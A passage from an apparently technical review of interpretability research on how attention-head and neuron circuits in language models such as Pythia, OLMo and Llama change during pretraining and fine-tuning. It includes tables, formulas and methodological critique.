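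This "circuit" is a set of heads with no edges between them, and it leaves out the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. The companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated eight or nine previous-token heads in each final model, and accuracy on the induction test fell to 0.3% or less. Accuracy was already very low before the ablation, at 4.05% in Pythia, 1.00% in OLMo and 4.80% in OLMoE.

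### Why high recall is compatible with low overlap

Two thirds of the final induction heads had passed the screen within the first 0.3% to 2% of training (by 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE). But the first circuit the screen found in each model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final one.

The two results are compatible because recall counts only the heads that end up in the final circuit. It ignores heads that pass early and later drop out. In Pythia, the results imply that five heads passed at 6 billion tokens. If we call them A, B, C, D and E, the final circuit is A, B and F:

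$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{A,B\}|}{|\{A,B,F\}|} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\{A,B\}|}{|\{A,B,C,D,E\}|} = \frac{2}{5}, \qquad J = \frac{|\{A,B\}|}{|\{A,B,C,D,E,F\}|} = \frac{2}{6}$$

A researcher who stopped at 6 billion tokens would have found two of the three final induction heads, but could not have told them apart from the three that would later drop out. The counts for the other models come from the same reasoning.

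| Model | Heads in first circuit | Heads in final circuit | In both | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.29 |

Pythia and OLMo have the same overlap for different reasons. In OLMo, the first induction head stayed and two more joined it. Heads were replaced only in Pythia and OLMoE. The OLMo figures conflict with each other. Xu reports three induction heads by 23 billion tokens and no dropouts, but also that the last of the three final heads did not qualify as an induction head until the end of training.

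Two random sets of five and three heads in Pythia would overlap by only about 0.015 on average, so the early circuit partly predicts the final one. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

Some of the changes are far too large to result from the choice of threshold. In OLMoE, the selectivity of head 7.15 fell from 165 to 3 and that of head 6.1 from 156 to 1, while that of head 9.8 rose from 25 to 165. The evidence from Pythia is less clear because the selectivity of head 5.7 fell from 164 only to about the threshold, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that lowering the threshold to 30 increases the final circuit from three heads to six.

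Turnover may also take a lot of training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training continued on a second collection of English web text. The same five heads counted as induction heads before and after (Jaccard index 1.00), but the continuation lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens.

### What became of the heads that dropped out

A head that no longer attends like an induction head may still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing random heads in the same layers. The result depended on what the head attended to after it stopped attending like an induction head.

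Some heads became attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token, whatever that token is. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as storing this surplus attention, which may add nothing to the head's output. Other heads became duplicate-token heads, the kind that detects the repeated name in IOI.

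The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The *z*-score is the number of standard deviations between the final effect and the average effect of the random controls, so a strongly negative value means the heads matter more than their neighbours.

| Ablated heads | First circuit | Final model | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
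| Pythia, final induction circuit | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, all heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE, head 10.2, became a sink | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE, head 6.1, became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE, head 3.15, always a duplicate-token head | – | −3.2 | −5.6 |
| OLMoE, heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | Below 0 |

The heads that became sinks stopped mattering, while head 6.1 still contributed almost as much as Pythia's whole final circuit. The comparison between heads 10.2 and 6.1 is the most informative because both are in the same model. It suggests that the difference between Pythia and OLMoE reflects what their heads turned into, and not necessarily the mixture-of-experts design.

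An attention screen can therefore include heads at an early checkpoint that later leave the circuit. At any checkpoint, such a screen also misses heads that support induction through a different attention pattern, such as head 3.15, whose induction selectivity never exceeded 1. Heads that joined OLMoE's circuit late also seem to have contributed slightly before they passed the screen.

The problem is larger for tasks that combine several steps. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) applied four attention screens to IOI in the same three models. The screen for previous-token heads found the most important heads in Pythia, while the screen for S-inhibition heads did so in OLMo and the screen for name movers did so in OLMoE. A screen that worked on one model could therefore lead researchers to the wrong heads in another.

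Xu says that duplicate-token heads contribute to induction by finding the earlier occurrence of A. This is plausible but does not follow from the standard mechanism, in which a previous-token head labels B with the token before it. Olsson and colleagues described a variant in GPT-2 where one head finds the earlier A and passes its position to the induction head, which then looks one token further on. That variant relies on position information in the residual stream. OLMoE encodes positions inside the attention calculation, so it would have to get this information some other way. The ablations show that the duplicate-token heads matter for the test, but showing how they matter would require path patching.

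The low accuracy in the final models also makes the ablation results less reliable. For a larger set of heads in Pythia, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated nine random control sets, which left accuracy between 0.65% and 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu used four to eight control draws for the turnover results, which gives only a rough estimate of the spread. Only OLMoE had heads that moved from induction to duplicate detection, so nobody knows how common this is.

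Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads behind it change. The ablations cast some doubt on that stability. Removing the early heads lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so both models must have been more than 10% accurate at that stage. By the end of training, their accuracy was below 5%. The behaviour on this test therefore changed along with the heads, though performance on natural text may have held up.

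### Attention sinks form on a different schedule

Induction heads and attention sinks both appear during pretraining, but Xu found that they spread through the model at different times. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first sampled checkpoint that met each condition.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint sampled | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
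| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu emphasises the gap between a model reaching three induction heads and reaching 50% sinks, which is a factor of about 11 in OLMo and 21 in OLMoE. The size of the gap depends on the chosen milestones, and with 10% sinks the factor for OLMoE is only 2. OLMo gives the clearest evidence that induction heads and sinks emerge at different times, because it already had induction heads at 52 billion tokens, when the screen classed none of its heads as sinks.

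The two groups also develop differently. Heads that became sinks stayed sinks in all three models, and their number grew, for example from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. No sinks formed in the first two layers at any checkpoint. This fits *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), which found that sinks in Llama-2 begin at the layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer.

Xu attributes the wide gap to models trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and treats OLMo and OLMoE as a comparison of architectures on the same data. However, the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists the training data as Dolma 1.7, a different collection. Only OLMoE was trained mostly on DCLM, which supplied about 95% of its data, as *OLMoE* by Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) reports. It also lists differences in training settings between OLMoE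 and the OLMo models. Neither the data nor the architecture can therefore explain the contrast on its own. Pythia, trained on a third collection, has the widest gap by the 50% milestone, a factor of almost 50.

The available checkpoints limit what we can learn about the start of this process. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when the model already had at least five induction heads. The first circuit observed there may have replaced earlier ones, and the true gap between induction heads and sinks could be wider. OLMo's first checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, is probably also too late to show the heads forming.

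In Pythia, the gap comes from Xu's choice of checkpoints. The main analysis skips from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, although EleutherAI published several checkpoints in between. In a separate calibration at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found a head with an induction selectivity of 125, so at least one induction head had formed well before the 6 billion in the table. The apparent jump in OLMo's sinks, from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, has the same limitation. Its developers planned a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which would put about 70 between the two that Xu compared. Those would be enough to show whether the change was sudden.

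## Task circuits that change while behaviour stays the same

When Xu followed induction heads through training, the models' accuracy on the test changed along with the heads. To see whether a circuit can change on its own, researchers need a task that the model does about equally well at several checkpoints. They also have to track three things separately:

- Behaviour: how well the model does the task.
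- Membership: which components the circuit contains.
- Algorithm: which steps those components carry out.

The invented table below shows how a model could solve IOI at three checkpoints, with the same logit difference each time.

| Checkpoint | Marks the repeated name | Passes the signal on | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Head A | Head B | Head C copies "Mary" |
| Middle | Head A | Head B | Head D copies "Mary" |
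| Late | Head A | Head B | Head D lowers the logit of "John" |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, head D replaces head C in the circuit, so the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5, but the behaviour and the algorithm stay the same. Between the middle and late checkpoints, the index is 1 because the heads are the same, but the model now suppresses the wrong name instead of copying the right one. Overlap alone therefore does not show whether the algorithm has changed.

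Average performance can also stay the same while individual answers change. Two checkpoints that are each 90% accurate could fail on entirely different prompts, and so give different answers on a fifth of all prompts. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra runs of each of the smaller Pythia models and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy, but their agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

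### Four tasks through pretraining

Tigges and colleagues did the founding study of how task circuits develop in language models. They used four tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns, in which the model completes "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" or "she". They measured behaviour in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance with at most 5% of the model's edges.

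Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of training tokens, and their performance rarely declined afterwards. The clearest exception was Pythia-70M, which got worse at agreement late in training. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. The relevant heads also appeared at similar token counts across models, with induction heads emerging soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion.

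Membership was less steady. Tigges and colleagues compared the components in each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints and smoothed the resulting Jaccard index *x*:

$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

Smoothing makes the long-term trend easier to see but makes sudden changes look smaller. If the index drops from 0.8 to 0.4 at one checkpoint, the smoothed value drops only to 0.6. Even so, the circuits in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M fluctuated sharply, and the pronoun circuits changed substantially late in training. Larger models had higher overlap and fewer abrupt changes. Without smoothing, overlap with the final circuit rose over training but fluctuated more.

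Circuits also contained more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and average circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task, though it was based on only six models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share the same role in larger models, rather than each head having a narrower one.

### Heads that take over each other's roles

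Tigges and colleagues scored individual heads in Pythia-160M at each checkpoint, using the usual tests for name movers, successor heads and other types. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head until late in training, when its score fell as head 11.0's rose. The model's performance on IOI and greater-than did not fall when these heads' scores fell.

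These scores measure what a head can do but not how much it contributes to the answer. Total successor behaviour in the greater-than circuits declined over training, but performance did not. Tigges and colleagues point out that this could happen if fewer heads behaved like successor heads but each had a larger effect on the logits.

### Testing three steps of the IOI algorithm

To test whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit in the final Pythia-160M model. It resembles the circuit in GPT-2 small, except that copy-suppression heads help the model by lowering the logit of the wrong name. They then used path patching to measure three steps at earlier checkpoints, counting only heads that behaved like the expected type.

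| Receiver of the signal | Heads that should supply it |
|---|---|
| Final logits | Name movers and copy-suppression heads |
| Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads |

For each step, let *e* be the change in the logit difference when a head's altered output acts through the receiver *R*. The score is the expected heads' share of the total effect:

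$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{expected}} |e_{h \to R}|}{\sum_{h \in \text{all heads}} |e_{h \to R}|}$$

After the circuit formed, the scores stayed roughly level in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write to the logits. Tigges and colleagues reason that a step's score would have dropped if unfamiliar heads had taken it over. They conclude that the algorithm persists even when different heads implement it.

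The scores are good evidence that the same types of head remained important. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm stayed the same, because each score can combine different ways of doing a step. Here are invented effects on the logits at two checkpoints:

| Heads | Earlier effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Copy-suppression heads | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All other heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
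| Score | 80% | 80% |

The score is the same, although the model has switched from mostly copying the right name to mostly suppressing the wrong one. In a milder example from the real models, Pythia-160M does not use duplicate-token heads for IOI while the larger models do, but the score for that step counts induction and duplicate-token heads together.

The scores also don't rule out other routes. A score of 60% means that heads outside the expected types supply 40% of the measured effect, and those heads could change without affecting the score. The total includes only attention heads, so a growing contribution from MLP blocks would not lower the score either. The criteria for counting a head were fairly loose. A head needed a copying score above 10% to count as a name mover, whereas Wang and colleagues' name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. A stricter test would measure the faithfulness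 of the three-step circuit at each checkpoint.

IOI is the only task on which Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm persists, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

### Agreement circuits shrink after the task is learned

Yao and colleagues tracked individual neurons involved in subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. In their test sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". A model gets credit only if it prefers the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. At training step 512, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and all were less than 2% accurate.

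Pythia-1B's accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000, or 1.4% of the way through training, and 94.8% at the end. The median accuracy for the Pythia-410M runs fell from 96.9% to 91.7% over the same period. The behaviour was therefore largely stable, and the remaining errors came from sentences whose two nouns differed in number. Pythia-1B's average preference for the right verb became slightly stronger, with the right verb going from about 25 to about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

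Over the same period, the circuit shrank. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank all MLP neurons at the subject's position. They then estimated how many of the highest-ranked neurons were needed to form a set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The table shows Pythia-1B and five of the ten Pythia-410M runs. The last column shows how many of the neurons in the smaller of the last two sets were also in the larger.

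| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 | Shared by last two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 2 | 345 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 | 23 of 23 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 | 34 of 36 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 | 0 of 12 |
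| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 | 1 of 35 |

In most runs, the neurons that mattered later in training were already important at earlier steps. Of the 83 neurons that mattered in Pythia-1B at step 5,000, 70 were among the 555 that mattered at step 2,000. The Jaccard index of the two sets is only 0.12 (70/568) because the sets differ so much in size.

The shrinkage appears with two versions of the RelP attribution score. With the first, adding the 16 highest-ranked neurons to the relevant heads recovered 12% of the necessity that 1,024 neurons would have added at step 2,000, and 52% by the end of training. With the alternative version, the figures were 11% and 55%.

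The trend depends more on the chosen threshold. When Yao and colleagues required 70% necessity and sufficiency instead of 50%, the set of neurons in Pythia-1B grew again at the end of training. They attribute this to the model relying more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb, which this measure leaves out. The evidence for shrinking is therefore stronger for the neurons at the subject than for the circuit as a whole.

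### From head L15H7 to head L13H7

The information about number also has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. During Pythia-1B's training, the head that carries most of it changed from L15H7 (head 7 in layer 15) to L13H7. The table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | At most 3.5% |
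| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Yao and colleagues then asked whether the neurons switched to the new head or whether new neurons came with it. For a neuron at the subject, they replaced its activation with the one from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. They repeated this while holding one head's input from that position fixed, so the change could not pass through that head:

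$$\text{effect through head} = \text{Suff}(\text{neuron}) - \text{Suff}(\text{neuron},\ \text{head held fixed})$$

If changing a neuron moves the model 6% of the way towards the other verb, but only 2% when attention head L15H7 is held fixed, then 4 percentage points of the effect pass through L15H7. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through L15H7. Many then acted through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most acted through L13H7. Both heads read from the residual stream, so a neuron in an early layer can affect either one without changing what it writes to the stream.

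Whether this counts as the same algorithm depends on how much detail we describe it in. At both stages, neurons register the subject's number, a head carries it forward and the output favours the matching verb. But the routes differ in how the head affects the output. L15H7 is in the last layer, where Pythia's MLP block runs in parallel with the heads, so this head can affect the answer only by writing directly to the output. L13H7 also feeds into neurons in layers 14 and 15, which then promote or suppress verb forms.

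L15H7 reads the number almost entirely from the subject, whereas by the end of training L13H7 also reads it from the preposition, with an effect about half as large as the subject's. The circuit kept its overall structure, but the model added a stage after the head and another source of number information before it.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from attention head L13H7 and 18 neurons. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. Eight neurons at the prediction position receive the head's signal. Three promote the right verb and five suppress it, and ablating those five increases the model's preference for the right verb by about a quarter.

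Yao and colleagues evaluated the circuit by the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. The intact model scores 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages lowers the score to 0.76, and replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number lowers it to −2.29. Replacing the whole input with that sentence gives −3.48.

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48-0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)} = 83\%$$

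The relevant comparison is with the whole region they searched: L13H7, the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15 at the prediction position. That region is 83% necessary and 88% sufficient, but it contains about 6,000 times as many neurons.

The circuit also worked on sentences unlike those used to find it. Its sufficiency was 80–89% for sentences with relative clauses and 82% for 80 examples from Wikipedia. It dropped to 42% when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb, perhaps because the last eight neurons respond only after a noun.

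Yao and colleagues do not present this as the complete mechanism. They chose the neurons partly from an attribution ranking and partly by other means, then removed three that contributed little. The circuit leaves out L15H2 and the neurons at the preposition, although both carry some information about number. It also excludes the first MLP block, because ablating that block at the subject damages the model's predictions more generally. The circuit's small size is therefore not directly comparable with the automatic neuron counts from earlier checkpoints.

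### Two runs whose circuits grew again

In Pythia-410M seeds 3 and 4, the neuron sets shrank and then suddenly grew. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified these seeds as the only outliers among the 50 Pythia runs they studied. Both had unusually poor final accuracy on standard benchmarks and loss spikes (sudden increases in prediction error) during training.

Yao and colleagues found that the circuits grew at the same time as the spikes, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to do the task and relearned it, but training ended before its circuit had shrunk again. Seed 3 kept its ability throughout, but its circuit grew and then shrank to 30 neurons, none of which had been among the 12 in the circuit at step 50,000.

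The sets in seeds 2 and 9 also grew late in training but kept nearly all their earlier neurons, so growth alone does not distinguish the runs. Seed 3 is the clearest case of the set of neurons changing while behaviour stayed stable, because its agreement performance held even though all the measured neurons were replaced. Yao and colleagues did not map the rest of its circuit at both stages, so we do not know whether the algorithm also stayed the same.

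### Different heads in equally accurate models

The leading head for agreement changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of them, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. No run had the same three most important heads at both points. The depth of the leading heads was more regular than their identity. At the end of training, they were on average 83% of the way through the model's layers, close to the position of L13H7 in Pythia-1B.

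He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten runs of Pythia-160M. They replaced selected heads' outputs at the last position with those from a second prompt and checked whether the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. They were looking for the smallest set of heads that could redirect the answer on more than 90% of prompts. All ten runs were 91–99% accurate on IOI, but the number of heads differed:

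| Heads in the smallest set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

The first three rows are exact, because He and colleagues tested every head individually and, where necessary, every pair. In the last run no pair was enough, but a search could have missed a sufficient set of three or four heads. These results are compatible with the finding that Pythia models use the same types of head for IOI, because one run may use a single name mover for a function that another run divides among three.

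Model size does not determine the number of heads either. In a family of instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital required two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but three in both a smaller and a larger model. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

Head numbers don't correspond across training runs, so researchers have to match heads by what they do. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each with different seeds. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their drop in stability was larger in deeper models. The residual stream varied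 less than the heads, which is consistent with models dividing similar work among their heads in different ways. But attention patterns show only where heads read from, so two closely matched heads could still write different information.

### How much change to expect at a fixed checkpoint

Two searches at the same checkpoint can return different circuits, so a change between checkpoints is informative only if it exceeds that variation. A simple comparison uses several samples of prompts at both checkpoints, *s* and *t*:

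$$\text{excess change} = \frac{J_{s,s}+J_{t,t}}{2} - J_{s,t}$$

Here *J* with a repeated subscript is the average overlap between circuits from different samples at one checkpoint, and *J* with two different subscripts is the average overlap between circuits from different checkpoints. Suppose the overlaps within the two checkpoints are 0.60 and 0.70, which gives a baseline of 0.65. If the overlap between the checkpoints is 0.62, the excess change is only 0.03, and training may have had little effect on the circuit. If the overlap between them is 0.25, the excess change is 0.40. The baseline must use both checkpoints because a circuit may be harder to estimate early in training.

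The baseline can be far below 1. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small, and Makou and colleagues found 0.59 for copying in Pythia-160M. These figures are for edges, whereas Tigges and colleagues compared components, which usually overlap more. But Tigges and colleagues report no baseline, and their IOI dataset had only 70 prompts, so small fluctuations in their overlap curves are weak evidence that the model changed.

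The method of comparison can also affect whether a circuit appears to have changed. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared dense and sparse versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs. The versions' top-ten lists of attention heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance.

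For example, suppose 40 heads tie for ten places. If a program always takes the heads with the lowest numbers, it will choose the same ten at every checkpoint, and the overlap will be 1. Two random choices of ten would share 2.5 heads on average, for an overlap of about 0.14.

He and colleagues reduced sampling problems by testing every checkpoint on the same 1,000 prompt pairs. They examined 56 checkpoints from the ten Pythia-160M runs on IOI, agreement, pronouns and induction. The size of the smallest set they found changed in 106 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy. This count includes changes at any of three thresholds, and some could be small, since a head that falls from 91% to 89% no longer passes a 90% threshold.

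In one run, the change was too large for that explanation. From step 20,000 onwards, its IOI accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the share of prompts on which the best single head could redirect the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads grew from one to five, changing size 12 times.

Small samples make such thresholds unreliable. If a head's true success rate is 88%, its estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it will sometimes exceed 90%. He et al. examined false claims that a circuit could work with one head fewer, in cases where the true rate was at most two points below the threshold. Estimates supported these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 15% of the time with 2,000.

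Even with the same prompts throughout, a finding may be specific to those prompts. Yao and colleagues also used one fixed set of prompts to rank neurons, which may have made the rankings look more alike across checkpoints. The decline of L15H7 from 51% to 4% is much harder to attribute to sampling, especially since it was gradual and L13H7 rose at the same time.

### Why circuits might reorganise

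Researchers have described turnover and shrinkage in more detail than they have explained them. The table lists the main candidate explanations.

| Possible cause | What it could explain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads compensate when one weakens | Stable behaviour during turnover | Not tested during training |
| Training drifts between equally good solutions | Turnover | Not tested in these models |
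| An early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for a sparse one | Shrinkage | Not tested |
| Loss spikes disrupt the circuit | Sudden growth and replacement | Matching dates in two runs |
| Weak control of weight size | Different heads in different runs | Tested across runs, not within one |
| The training data change | Declining importance of a circuit | Observed, but behaviour changed too |

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may keep performance stable while attention heads change roles. Researchers could test this by ablating head 4.6 in Pythia-160M shortly before it stops acting as a name mover. If the heads that normally replace it take over immediately, the backup was already in place. If performance drops and recovers only with more training, the model has to learn the replacement.

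Drift is possible if the loss depends only on the sum of several heads' contributions, because training can then decrease one head's contribution and increase another's without affecting the answer. This would explain why the leading heads in Pythia-410M move in no consistent direction, but not why the number of important neurons usually falls.

To explain why the circuit shrinks, Yao and colleagues propose that the model first builds a circuit from features that happen to be useful, and that this circuit then guides the growth of a more specialised one. They compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a simpler, more general one. Seed 3's circuit shrank again after its loss spike, which suggests a persistent pressure towards smaller circuits but does not identify its source. Researchers could test the proposal directly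 by suppressing the first circuit's neurons during training and checking whether the sparse circuit still forms.

Changes in the training data may also alter circuits. OLMo-2-1B's circuits became less uniform across examples during training, and Li and Subramani found that the necessity of its IOI circuit fell from 50–70% to 9–13% after the final phase, which used curated data. IOI accuracy also changed in that phase, so this is not an example of a circuit changing while behaviour stays the same.

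Only weight decay has been tested experimentally. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. Heads were substantially more similar across runs with AdamW. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, which is consistent with weight growth contributing to the differences. But even if weight decay makes heads more similar across runs, it may not keep the same heads in place within one run. Testing that would require following circuits through training with and without weight decay.

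## What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as conversations or arithmetic problems. Circuits can change during pretraining while behaviour stays the same, so a circuit found in a base model may not describe the fine-tuned version that people actually use. Further training could affect a circuit in three ways:

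- Strengthening: the same components carry out the same steps through the same edges, but more reliably.
- Rearrangement: the same components pass information along different edges.
- Replacement: other components take over, and the old ones stop mattering.

Measuring how much the circuits found before and after tuning overlap cannot distinguish these outcomes, because two searches of an unchanged model can also return different edges. Running the old circuit inside the tuned model is more informative.

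| Test in the fine-tuned model | Strengthening | Rearrangement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the old edges | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Keep the old components with all their edges | Works | Works | Fails |
| Ablate the old components | Task fails | Task fails | Little effect |

These cases are idealised, and a real model may show a mixture of them. Because of self-repair, the last test can indicate replacement even when the old components still perform the task.

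### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) argued early on that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

They compared it with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic problems. Goat's developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas FLoat's training updated the weights directly. Neither Goat nor FLoat was trained on the box task, yet both became much better at it.

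Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama, which fall into four groups. The first group, at an earlier mention of the box label, reads the structure of the label's clause. The second finds the position of the correct object, the third carries that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth attends to that position and copies the object. They then ran the same heads in each tuned model, with all other heads mean-ablated and the MLP blocks intact.

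| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so fine-tuning is very unlikely to have replaced the original circuit. The heads also kept their functions. When the researchers patched in the position signal from another prompt, the tuned models tended to name the object at the corresponding position, as Llama did.

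To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompt through Goat and Llama and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama with Goat's. Patching the heads that copy the object raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and patching the heads that carry the position also helped substantially. Patching in FLoat's activations had similar effects.

The result for the position heads is more informative because it means Llama can still use the tuned model's internal signal. The copying heads act last, so patching them would help Llama no matter where in the circuit the improvement arose.

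The test kept whole heads, with all their edges, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning strengthened the circuit or rearranged its edges. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat separately, they found the same four groups, connected in the same general way, but that gives little information about individual edges.

The second limit concerns the claim that tuning added heads to the circuit. The researchers inferred this because the new searches returned 175 heads per model, including 54 of Llama's 72. However, they started with 90 candidate heads in Llama and 200 in the tuned models before pruning, which could account for much of the difference. Goat's circuit also reached 77% when run alone in Llama, 11 points above Llama's own circuit, so at least some of the "added" heads were already useful before tuning.

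### Arithmetic the model could not do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks with low initial accuracy. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Accuracy rose from 18% to about 80% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to about 92% on sequences.

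At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. To compare the circuits before and after tuning, they kept only edges with scores above the 95th percentile. They also calculated an average rate of change over *n* steps between checkpoints:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\text{members that changed from } t \text{ to } t+1}{\text{members of the initial circuit}} \times 100\%$$

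Edges changed two to three times as fast as components. Edges also changed faster than components under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while edges were added and removed mostly in the middle layers. Early layers changed little, and changes became smaller as training progressed. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rearranges edges to form a new circuit.

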